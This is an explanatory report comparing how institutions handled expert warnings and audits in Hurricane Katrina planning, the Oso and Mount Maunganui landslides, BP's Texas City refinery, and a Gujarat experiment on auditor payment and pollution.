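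At the transport workshop, participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but were less than 10% done "when you consider the buses and the people". About 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. The city's emergency chief said it had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. The group agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in place 50 hours before landfall. They wrote "Local/State/Federal" beside the buses, and the same list plus volunteers beside the drivers. No level of government arranged the buses. By the workshop's timeline, the buses should already have been in place when IEM delivered a draft of the transport plan on 27 August, two days before the storm.

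The unfinished drafts helped. Brown told the Senate investigators that copies were all over FEMA as Katrina approached, and the official in charge of the federal response in Louisiana brought in IEM's staff to remind people what they had agreed. Rescue crews used the July workshop's "lily pad" method, in which boats and helicopters dropped people on nearby high ground and went straight back for more, while other teams were supposed to take the survivors on to medical centres. Officials also set up two of the three medical staging areas that workshop participants had chosen, and Beriwal said almost 100,000 people passed through two such centres. She quoted a federal official's guess that responders had used almost 75% of the plan to some degree, though her company had an interest in a high figure.

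Crews got thousands of people out of the water and onto the lily pads, but because the buses were missing, many were stuck there for days without food or water. Overall, *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate inquiry's report, credits officials with using some of the draft concepts successfully but concludes that they ignored or neglected many of the exercise's warnings. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House committee's report on Katrina, judges the federal government unprepared, but says that in some respects FEMA's response was larger than any before it and would have been enough for a lesser disaster.

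The best explanation for the failure to arrange buses is that no single agency was responsible for them. Everyone at the workshop knew buses were needed, but the timeline assigned the job to every level of government. The cost of drivers and contracts may also have contributed, but an agency with sole responsibility would at least have had to ask for the money.

Money and time better explain why the whole plan was unfinished. Beriwal said that planning, training and exercises normally take two and a half to four and a half years. If FEMA had agreed to Louisiana's request in August 2000, even the slowest schedule would have ended in early 2005, about six months before Katrina. The state's planners kept pushing for the project during those years, but they relied on FEMA's budget. The Senate investigators thought Louisiana should have considered covering small funding gaps itself, such as the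 travel costs.

### Oso

The hill above Steelhead Drive, a riverside neighbourhood near Oso, had slid so often over half a century that people called it the Hazel Landslide. In 1999 Daniel Miller, a geomorphologist who studies how landforms change, examined it for the US Army Corps of Engineers. According to AP's *Scientist warned of mudslide danger 15 years ago* (2014), he described steep soil with nothing to bind it, over layers of silt and sand that could give way in a "large catastrophic failure". He also wrote that he had no basis for estimating how often or when the slope would slide. A Corps spokeswoman later said the agency apparently wanted the report as a feasibility study for restoring the river's ecosystem, not as a risk assessment.

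Around the same time, Tracy Drury, a geotechnical consultant, warned more bluntly of a "significant risk to human lives and private property". Snohomish County considered buying out the people who lived there, but Drury expected this to be difficult because some owners would not want to leave. According to AP, he suggested placing a log structure in the river instead, to stop the water eroding the foot of the hill, and the Stillaguamish Tribe eventually built one. This followed Drury's recommendation but left the residents where they were. In January 2006 a major slide destroyed no houses but pushed the river closer to them. Seven more homes went up in the area afterwards.

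The county received another warning in 2010, in a plan it had commissioned to comply with a federal law. The plan, by the engineering firm Tetra Tech, covered every natural hazard in the county and marked dozens of steep areas as the most prone to landslides. The Seattle Times (2014) reported that the Steelhead Drive neighbourhood was among them because of its slope and a type of soil linked to slides. Rob Flaner, one of the plan's main authors, said county officials received the plan and then held public meetings, which few people attended.

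On 22 March 2014, after weeks of heavy rain, the hillside collapsed. The mud flattened about two dozen homes, blocked the river and killed 43 people.

Reporters soon found the 1999 study and asked the Corps whether it should have acted on the findings. Its spokeswoman replied, "We don't have jurisdiction to do anything," and said zoning was a local responsibility. County officials said they had not been aware of the study. If both statements are true, as they may well be, the warning went to an agency with no power to act on it and never reached the county, which is very close to Turner's account of how disasters arise.

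Not knowing about Miller's study is a weak excuse for the county, however, because it had discussed a buyout and commissioned the 2010 plan. Two days after the slide, the head of its emergency management department said people had considered the hillside "very safe". The county executive, who had taken office the year before, said he was not familiar with the 2010 plan. Some residents told reporters they had never heard that the county was thinking of buying them out. Davis Hargrave, an architect who lost his second home, pointed out that the county had no trouble sending utility bills but had not sent "even a postcard" about the hill.

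Neighbouring King County had bought 225 flood-prone properties since 1990 for $65 million, or about $290,000 each. At that price, the two dozen or so homes that the slide flattened would have cost about $7 million, less than the $10 million that the governor estimated in losses to homes and property. But to buy only those homes, Snohomish County would have had to know which hill would collapse. Tetra Tech counted 2,676 buildings at risk from landslides in the unincorporated parts of the county alone, and buying them all at the same price would have cost over $770 million. As of 2010, nobody had linked any death in the county to a landslide. Steelhead Drive would have been a strong candidate if the county had started with the most dangerous areas, but there were dozens of such areas.

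The law also discouraged the county from acting. Lawyers told AP that a landowner could sue a local government in Washington for refusing a building permit, but nobody could sue it for granting one. The government was generally not liable for a landslide unless, for example, it had told residents they were safe or had tried to fix the hazard and made it worse. One of the lawyers, who had represented landslide victims, said this pressured agencies to issue permits "even when they think they know better". In October 2016 the state of Washington agreed to pay $50 million to survivors and relatives of the dead, and the timber company that had logged above the slope agreed to pay $10 million. The courts dismissed the claims against the county.

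The lack of an owner explains what happened to Miller's study better than it explains what the county did. The county had the power to limit building on the land and offer to buy it, and it had evidence of the danger from other sources. Cost and uncertainty seem to better explain why the county didn't buy the land, and permit law why it allowed new homes. Neither explains why it didn't write to residents. Letters to a few dozen households would have cost almost nothing, and the lawyers described no rule that would have penalized the county for warning them. Perhaps nobody at the county was responsible for telling residents what the experts had found, beyond holding a public meeting.

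### Mount Maunganui

Mauao, or Mount Maunganui, is a volcanic dome at the edge of the city of Tauranga. A trust owns most of the mountain on behalf of three iwi (Māori tribes), and a joint board that includes the city council manages it. The council owns and runs the campsite at the foot of the mountain. On 21 January 2026 Tauranga had its wettest day on record, according to the Department of Internal Affairs. The storm set off 42 landslides on Mauao. Shortly before 9.30 am on 22 January, one of them flowed into the campsite and killed six people, two of them aged 15.

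The mayor announced an external review the following day, and the council appointed Paul Davison, a retired High Court judge, to carry it out. He reported in August, and Tauranga City Council's *External review frequently asked questions* summarises his findings. Experts had been telling the council about the landslide risk at the campsite since 1999. In December 2023, and again in June 2025, geotechnical consultants recommended a trigger action response plan, which sets out in advance what staff will do when they observe certain signs, such as moving campers away from the slope once rainfall passes a certain level. The council had not drawn one up by the day of the landslide.

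Davison found that, under a proper plan, either the rainfall or the muddy water people saw coming from the site would have triggered an evacuation. If the council had cleared the area and kept it clear, the six people would probably have lived. He gave four reasons why the recommendation lapsed. The council had not assigned the risk to anyone, had not clearly transferred or recorded responsibility for it, had not tracked the recommendations to completion, and had not raised the matter with more senior people.

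The rival explanations are much weaker here than at Oso. Davison called the measure effective and inexpensive, in a passage quoted on Eos's Landslide Blog. It required a written plan, someone to watch for the triggers and a willingness to move campers, but no retaining wall. He accepted that nobody could have known the slope would fail that morning, but a response plan doesn't depend on such a forecast. The council ran the campsite, so it could clear it without the consent of dozens of homeowners. The mountain's split ownership might have complicated work on the slope above, and Davison recommended closer co-ordination there, but it was no obstacle to evacuating the people below.

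Engineers did disagree about landslides elsewhere in the city. Their maps show a runout zone, the area debris might reach, based on the height of the slope. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Council warned over landslide zones 20 years ago*, a 2025 study by the engineering consultants WSP suggested halving the zone, from four metres of ground for every metre of height to two. ENGEO's peer review for the same project, *Tauranga City Landslide Hazard Analysis* (2024), had asked WSP to justify what looked like "a quite conservative" zone, one that might be larger than necessary. Such disagreements affect which houses fall inside the zone, but they don't explain why the campsite had no response plan, because WSP's study covered the seaside neighbourhoods and left out Mauao itself. Davison recommended a central register of hazard reports, which would at least have put the warnings about the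 campsite in the same place as the maps of the suburbs.

General manager Reneke van Soest told councillors after the review that she was accountable for Mauao and the campsite, but had been in the role for only eight or nine weeks when the landslide happened, InfrastructureNews reported. Another general manager, who had joined the council in 2001, said she had since learned of information she had not known. Being responsible for a place is evidently different from being responsible for a particular risk there. A new manager can act on old advice only if her predecessor hands it over or she finds it in a record, and the council had no reliable system for either.

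This makes Mount Maunganui the clearest support among these cases for the claim that reports lapse when nobody is responsible for acting on them, though there is reason for caution because the council commissioned the review and set its terms, and a finding of systemic failure spares individual staff. But Davison's conclusions were harsh, and outsiders can check them against the 720 documents the council has published about the landslide. A harder question is why nobody at the council had this responsibility for so long, given that the first reports dated from 1999. This may partly have been because the council did not treat the hazard as urgent, in which case making someone responsible would have helped less than the review implies.

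The Landslide Blog agreed with nearly all of Davison's report but raised the concern that he trusted response plans too much. Equipment fails, people tire of false alarms, and some refuse to leave. These problems might have mattered less that morning, because the region was already under a state of emergency and people at the site had begun to raise the alarm before the slope gave way. A plan for one campsite is cheap, but the blog noted that New Zealand has a great many populated sites with a comparable risk, and that extending the recommendation to all of them would be a heavy burden for a small country.

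The council published the report on 19 August and accepted its findings and recommendations the same day. In the council's statement that day (Tauranga City Council, 2026), the mayor said he had apologised to each family, and the chief executive promised to implement the recommendations in full. Councillors told the chief executive to present a detailed plan on 1 September, with measurable indicators of improvement. The council's summary lists ten systemic recommendations, while *Mahe Drysdale on Mt Maunganui landslide* (1News, 2026) gives the total for the whole report as 20.

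In March, after the landslide, WSP's *Preliminary Geotechnical Appraisal Report* (2026) had already repeated the central advice to the council, stating that its findings supported a trigger action response plan for public safety. Davison wants the council to require such a plan at every populated site it controls where the risk to life from a natural hazard is medium or higher, and to name who holds each responsibility. He also recommended a single accountable owner for every risk to life and independent assurance of the monitoring at known hazard sites. The council's statement makes the chief executive, who reports to the councillors, responsible for improving its systems, but it does not say who outside the council will check that he has done so.

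## BP Texas City before and after the 2005 explosion

The council that ran the Mount Maunganui campsite had no system for tracking whether its experts' advice was carried out. BP's oil refinery at Texas City, near Houston, had a manager in charge, a group responsible for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) and a running count of completed safety actions. Before part of the refinery exploded on 23 March 2005, its managers had also received several studies warning of a serious accident. Afterwards BP accepted the advice of an outside panel and appointed a monitor to report on its progress, which allows a comparison of how one company handled advice with and without a monitor.

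The explosion happened while operators were restarting a unit that makes an ingredient of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a drum and shot out of the drum's vent stack, which had no flare to burn off the vapour. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), puts the toll at 15 dead and 180 injured. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

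### Three years of warnings

BP took over the Texas City refinery in 1999 when it merged with Amoco. In 2002 the new director of BP's Houston-area sites thought the refinery's equipment was "in complete decline" and ordered a study. The study team called its findings "urgent and far-reaching". It feared a major accident because the refinery had released hydrocarbons more than 80 times in 2000 and 2001. Executives in London also saw the study.

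The team recommended raising maintenance spending by $235 million, mostly for infrastructure such as storage tanks, docks and utilities. It did not estimate the cost of repairs to the process units, where the refining takes place, and proposed a further study of what they needed. BP never carried out that study, and the explosion occurred in a process unit.

A follow-up review attributed the site's poor state to a decade of reduced spending, including a 41% cut in maintenance between 1992 and 1999. The reviewers wrote that staff accepted cuts "without challenge", but managers had some room to object. The head of one BP refinery refused to make the full 25% cost cut that the company demanded in 1999 because he thought it was unsafe, while Texas City came close to the target.

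In October 2002, shortly after the first study, BP's head of refining warned that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Texas City's managers nevertheless proposed a five-year, $150 million repair programme in 2003, again mostly for infrastructure. That September, a company audit found the plant still in poor condition and safety actions left overdue "without intervention". The site's leader was disappointed because many of the same problems had come up before. Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but a significant part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

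Earlier advice about the drum that overflowed had also gone unheeded. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum and stack as unsafe, but withdrew the citation in a settlement after Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. There had been warning signs in the tower too. In more than three-quarters of its startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge. These incidents had not caused a disaster, much like the flaws that NASA's engineers learned to tolerate.

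BP's own staff did much of this work, so most of these studies were not strictly third-party assessments. They are still relevant because BP had the findings and people to act on them, and it measured whether they did. The refinery aimed to complete 90% of its process safety actions on time. It completed 95% on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and at the end of that year it had completed just 33% of the actions from incident investigations. The manager responsible for process safety said the overall rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. The change may explain the decline, but budgets were also tight in those years, and some of the actions recorded as complete may have been done only on paper.

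### The Telos survey

Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004. Late that year the refinery's manager, Don Parus, hired the Telos Group, a safety-culture consultancy, to find out the "brutal facts" about the site. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including members of the leadership team and 69 supervisors. They delivered their report in January 2005, about nine weeks before the explosion.

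Workers blamed accidents mainly on pressure to keep producing, lack of time and too few staff. They ranked "making money" as management's top priority and "people" as its lowest, according to ISHN's *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*. They also thought managers focused too much on seat belts and too little on the risk of explosions. The consultants described "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and told managers they had never seen such intense worry among those closest to the equipment.

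A survey like this measures what people believe, and frightened or resentful staff may exaggerate. But contractors who also knew other plants in the area pointed out hazards they said did not exist elsewhere. An industry comparison for 2004 supported their account, ranking Texas City last among 29 Gulf Coast refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run.

The consultants also explained why managers might put off repairs. Injuries and overspending counted against a manager immediately, but the consequences of neglected maintenance might arrive "on someone else's watch". That was a realistic expectation at Texas City, which had nine plant managers between 1997 and the outside panel's report in 2007.

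Parus and his leadership team read and accepted the report. In February they presented the main findings in Houston to two senior refining executives, including the company's vice president for refining. ISHN's *BP's own experts knew of risks at Texas plant* (2006) cites a CBS report that Parus had told his bosses in London that most workers felt the plant was unsafe. On 17 March he sent a summary of the results to all the refinery's supervisors. In the same message he said that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", and that the refinery had made over $1 billion in profit the year before, more than any other BP refinery.

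Telos therefore reached the people who could act on its findings, but they planned little that would fix the problems it had found. In late 2004 BP's refining leaders had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. Parus told them it was too deep and got less than half of it restored. At the February meeting his team asked for another $41 million of the cut to be restored, but only in the 2006 budget. The refinery's main safety programmes at the time focused on making workers follow the rules. In its safety plan of 15 March, the refinery predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

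Parus had commissioned the report, accepted responsibility for its findings and argued for more money, so a lack of ownership is a poor explanation here. He had authority over the site, but executives above him set the budget, so he owned the report only partly at best. He does not seem to have wanted the survey for show, since he sent its most embarrassing findings to his superiors.

Money explains more, though BP could certainly have afforded repairs, since the $41 million was about 4% of the refinery's 2004 profit. The CSB blamed budget cuts and pressure to produce, but BP disputed this. In EHS Today's *CSB*, a company spokesman noted that BP's own investigation had not identified funding as a root cause. EHS Today's *BP Report* recounts that a separate BP review put Parus and two of the executives above him among the four managers it considered most accountable. In 2004 Parus's team had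 adopted a target of cutting maintenance spending by 25%, so the pressure to cut costs did not come only from London.

BP judged safety largely by the rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, and Texas City's rate was low. But a refinery can have a low injury rate for years and still be close to an explosion. According to BP's safety chief for refining, executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

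Even a prompt response to the Telos survey might not have prevented the explosion. Nine weeks was too short to rebuild an ageing unit, and none of the findings the CSB quotes concerned the drum or the trailers. Staff could have moved the trailers or repaired the instruments that managers already knew were faulty, but the survey gave them no particular reason to do either first. The 2002 study was a better opportunity because BP had more than two years to act on it.

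### The Baker panel and its monitor

Two more serious accidents hit the refinery that summer. On 17 August 2005 the CSB urged BP to set up an independent panel to examine safety at all five of its American refineries. This was the first urgent recommendation the CSB had ever issued, according to the *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*. The CSB asked BP to fund the panel and give it full access to company records and employees. BP agreed, and in October it announced an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included a retired admiral who had run the navy's nuclear reactors, a trade union's safety specialist and an engineering professor.

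In *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007) found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries and concluded that BP had relied too heavily on injury rates. They let BP check their facts but took sole responsibility for the content. Their remit did not include determining what had caused the explosion.

Their ten recommendations were mostly about how BP managed safety. The first five called for leadership from the top of the company, a comprehensive system for managing process safety, more expertise, a stronger safety culture and clear accountability. Chemical Processing summarises the others as follows.

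- Give refinery managers better and more co-ordinated support on process safety.
- Measure process safety with leading indicators, such as the share of inspections done on time, and lagging ones, such as near misses.
- Set up an effective system for auditing process safety.
- Have the board of directors monitor progress, with help from an independent monitor.
- Become a leader in process safety within the industry.

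The panel's recommendation on board monitoring would have helped in most of the cases so far. As quoted in Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*, it asked BP's board to hire an independent monitor, who would report to the board every year for at least five years. The board was also to publish its own yearly report. Unlike the public inquiries in Britain, the panel had arranged for checks to continue after it disbanded.

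BP announced on 16 January 2007, the day the panel's report came out, that it would implement the recommendations. It would then carry out "a more thorough review" before planning further action at the refineries, Reliable Plant reported. Chief executive John Browne said in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* that BP had already been working on many of the recommendations for a year or more. If so, some of the progress after 2007 came from decisions BP made before the panel reported.

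In May the board chose L. Duane Wilson as its independent expert, and he reported on progress for five years. PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007) notes that Wilson had been a member of the panel. He therefore knew what it had meant by each recommendation, but he also had some stake in the recommendations succeeding, and he reported to the board of the company he was judging. His task was to report on the work, which the directors and BP's managers were responsible for carrying out.

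### The penalty of 2009

BP was under a separate and stricter obligation at Texas City. In September 2005 it had settled OSHA's case over the explosion by paying $21 million and agreeing to let an independent auditor examine how the refinery managed process safety. The settlement legally required BP to carry out every feasible recommendation the auditor made and gave it four years, until 22 September 2009, to correct the hazards.

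The auditor reported in June 2006 and recommended, among other things, that BP apply an industry standard to its safety instrumented systems, which are automatic controls that bring a process to a safe state when something goes wrong. OSHA began a comprehensive inspection in May 2009 that led to the largest penalty it had ever proposed. OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* breaks down the penalty.

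| Alleged failure | Instances | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for automatic safety systems not applied, as the settlement required | 242 | $50.8 million |
| Studies of pressure-relief devices not done, as the settlement required | 28 | $5.9 million |
| New violations involving pressure-relief devices | 411 | $28.8 million |
| New violations over operating limits missing from procedures | 28 | $2.0 million |
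| Total | 709 | $87.4 million |

The 242 instances in the first row are the clearest evidence here of what happened to outside advice. An auditor had made the recommendation, BP was legally bound to follow it if feasible, and more than three years later OSHA judged that BP had not. The size of the fine is a weaker measure of the danger, because OSHA charged the same amount for each uncorrected item. The U.S. Department of Labor explained that this amount was $7,000 a day for 30 days.

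BP rejected the charge. Keith Casey, the refinery's manager by then, said in Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath* that the company believed it was "in full compliance with the settlement agreement". He was disappointed that OSHA had acted before the commission that reviews its decisions had fully considered the matter. OSHA accepted that the plant had improved, according to Convenience Store News' *BP Agrees to $13M Settlement With OSHA*.

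The later settlements suggest that OSHA had the better case on the old promises. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected items, or 89% of the penalty OSHA had originally proposed. It also allocated $500 million to a safety programme running until March 2012, according to OSHA's *BP Settlement Agreement Fact Sheet*. BP did better on the 439 new violations. It settled 409 of them in 2012 for $13 million, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations*. OSHA had first proposed more than twice that amount for them. Companies settle for many reasons, though, so neither payment proves who was right.

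BP had accepted all the main advice by this point. Parus's team accepted the Telos findings, the company signed the 2005 settlement, and it accepted the panel's recommendations before working out everything they would require. BP's acceptance of advice was therefore a poor predictor of whether anyone would correct a particular hazard.

There was a different reason why problems went uncorrected despite monitoring. Wilson tracked BP's progress on ten broad recommendations about how it ran five refineries, while OSHA's inspectors checked individual valves and safety systems at one of them. BP could deserve credit for improving its leadership, expertise and indicators while hundreds of specific items at Texas City still fell short of the auditor's standard. An accurate account of its progress on the Baker report could therefore have been encouraging.

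OSHA might also have found the problem sooner. It inspected the refinery 17 times in the four years after the explosion, but it started the comprehensive inspection less than five months before BP's deadline. Before that inspection began, in July 2008, victims of the explosion published a report they had commissioned, which concluded that BP was still breaking federal safety laws at the refinery. They wanted to stop a criminal plea deal that they considered too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Refinery Violations Could Lead to Another Major Accident* (2008), so they had a reason to make the refinery look bad. But OSHA reached a similar conclusion the following year.

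### Whether the monitor made the difference

BP did much more with outside advice after the explosion than before it, but Wilson's appointment was only one of many changes, and BP was under so much pressure that it might have acted without a monitor. The explosion had killed fifteen people and cost more than $1.5 billion. BP also faced lawsuits, national television coverage and the criminal case, in which the plea deal provided for a $50 million fine and three years' probation. Four more workers died at the refinery between 2006 and 2008. Most of those deaths, which included an electrocution and a collision with a front-end loader, had little to do with process safety, but they kept the refinery in the news.

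A better comparison is advice that BP received twice. In 2003 Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported on a series of accidents at BP's refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland. The agency told the company that injury rates were not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident, and that it needed separate measures of process safety. BP's leaders passed the lessons on to their refineries but did not make sure that anything changed. In 2007 Baker and colleagues gave BP much the same advice about indicators. This time BP acted on it, and by 2016 directors and senior managers were regularly reviewing a range of leading and lagging indicators, according to CSB (2016).

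BP received the same advice both times, so neither poor advice nor corporate ignorance can explain why it neglected that advice the first time. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the monitor from the effect of the disaster, because BP had neither in 2003 and both by 2007. Separating them would require a company that appointed a monitor without a disaster, or one that had a disaster and no monitor.

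There is some evidence that deaths alone were not enough to make managers improve the condition of the plant. Accidents had killed 23 workers at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. After the three deaths in 2004, managers showed supervisors photographs of the dead and told them that Texas City was "not a safe place to work". They then launched another drive to make people follow the rules. Deaths created a demand for action, but managers still chose the action, and they tried to change workers' behaviour rather than the plant.

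The 2009 inspection also suggests that appointing a monitor is not enough. The auditor's advice at Texas City had stronger backing than the panel's, yet OSHA still found 270 failures to carry out the settlement. The inspection revealed these failures, and the fine gave BP a reason to stop arguing and fix them. The 2010 agreement then combined money with much closer checking, including regular meetings, frequent site visits and quarterly reports to OSHA, according to ProgramBusiness' *BP Unit Fined Record Amount for 2005 Refinery Explosion in Texas*. The penalty and the checking probably worked better together than either would have alone, though BP's record does not allow their effects to be separated.

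The CSB also tracked its own recommendations. It issued 26 over the explosion, 12 of them to BP, and its *Investigation Digest* (2025) lists all as closed except one addressed to OSHA. Some took a long time to close. The CSB closed one to BP's board in May 2016, nine years after issuing it, and recorded the result as an acceptable alternative to what it had asked for. By then, the board had added several directors with relevant experience, and BP was still using an independent expert on refinery safety after the five years that Baker and colleagues had asked for.

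## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

BP paid for the Baker panel, and its board chose the monitor who checked on progress. We can't compare the result with what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the monitor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a comparison of this kind for pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor at about half of the factories and left the usual arrangement in place at the rest. Auditors became far more truthful under the new arrangement, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

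### How the old audits worked

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the board's inspections were not enough and set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the plant's air and water pollution. They then sent the board and the plant a report recommending ways for the plant to control its pollution.

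Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as companies usually do with their accountants. An audit firm known for leniency could expect more work, and one that reported a violation might lose the client. Auditors had this incentive even though the rules looked strict. Each team of four needed the right scientific degrees and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm had to give up a client after three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure.

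Audit prices suggest that many auditors did not take all the readings. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, and most of the plants made textiles. Before the experiment, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

The reports went to the board, which had the power to act on them but thought they were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished because the board was not following up on them, and lost. The reports went unused mainly because they were inaccurate, and the board was right not to rely on them.

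### Four changes to the system

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system that differed from the old one in four ways.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
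- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Money raised for the study funded the central pool, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on the plants.

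Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings from the pipes and chimneys of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

### What the auditors reported

The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit and the share just within it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The figures for all pollutants are approximate because they combine several of the article's estimates.

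| | Old system: auditors | Old system: back-checks | New system: auditors | New system: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just within the limit, all pollutants | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Just within the limit, airborne particles | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

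The auditors' readings for airborne particles make it hard to believe that the old errors were honest. Nearly three-quarters of the readings fell just under the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, where an auditor making up a number would have good reason to put it, since it would pass without attracting attention. If plants had really been cleaning up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too, but 59% of them were over the limit. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a safe number cost less than measuring a low one.

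The new system changed how firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system. A stricter comparison of each firm's errors against the back-checks points the same way, but it rests on far fewer readings and could be due to chance. Firms that had been misreporting changed their behaviour when the incentives changed, though some false reporting remained. This seems to conflict with some scholars' argument that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

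### Why the factories cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants themselves. On average it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and for water pollutants alone it was 0.30 lower. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. One of the water tests measures how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river. At plants that discharged without further treatment, the standard deviation on this test was 203 milligrams per litre, the average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams, which would leave an average plant at about 130, still far above the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

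The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty. Air pollution barely changed, and the result for water is borderline statistically significant. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the overall effect from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers think these high readings are genuine because the plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also high. Plants in the treatment group probably reduced their pollution, but it is hard to say by how much.

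A factory's managers presumably have a fair idea of how much it pollutes, so an honest auditor may tell them little they don't know, but the regulator finds out too. Gujarat's board used its harshest penalties (closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity) mainly against the worst offenders. It imposed them in under 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit. The threat was real, since about a tenth of the plants had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the study.

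Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleaning up would cost a very dirty plant 500,000 rupees and losing its electricity would cost 2 million. If a false report keeps the risk of disconnection at 10%, the plant's expected loss is 200,000 rupees, and polluting is cheaper. If a truthful report raises the risk to 70%, the expected loss is 1.4 million, and cleaning up is cheaper. At a plant only slightly over the limit, a truthful report might raise the risk from 2% to 8%, for an expected loss of 160,000 rupees, and the plant would keep polluting. The results fit this pattern, since nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest fifth of readings.

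This explanation is an inference from how the board usually behaved. The penalty figures come from the board's own inspections, so they show what factories had reason to fear from an honest audit, but not how the board used the new reports. The researchers also measured pollution, which a plant could reduce without following any of its auditor's recommendations. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year under either system, despite the threat of closure.

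The experiment still helps test the claim that reports go unheeded because nobody is responsible for acting on them. Plants in both groups had managers who could fix the problem and answered to the same regulator, so a difference in responsibility can't explain why one group cleaned up more than the other. Having someone responsible may have been necessary for the cleanup, though. The experiment can't rule that out because every plant had such a manager.

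The reform seems to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues put its cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because the costs include buying pollution equipment but not running it.

### More inspections, little more action

Over roughly the same period, the researchers tested whether the board could reduce pollution by inspecting plants more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate made plants only slightly more likely to comply.

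This trial covered 960 plants in three districts, and 481 of the plants received extra inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, each of the 481 was due at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That works out at about three inspections a year. The board's engineers and scientists carried them out but could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

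Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Replication Data for: The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that the board was twice as likely to cite plants that received extra inspections for violations, but no more likely to penalise them. The board followed up the extra inspections in the same way as its usual ones and often penalised extreme violators. The researchers attribute the lack of additional penalties to inspectors finding fewer extreme violators on random visits. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Many of the extra visits therefore went to plants whose violations were too small to bring a penalty.

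The researchers estimate that an inspection the board chose cut pollution three times as much as one assigned at random. That estimate comes from a model that assumes the board sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. The experiment itself supports the simpler conclusion that more scrutiny can double the number of findings without leading to much more action. A company that brings in more auditors could get the same result if most of what they find is too minor for anyone to insist on a fix.

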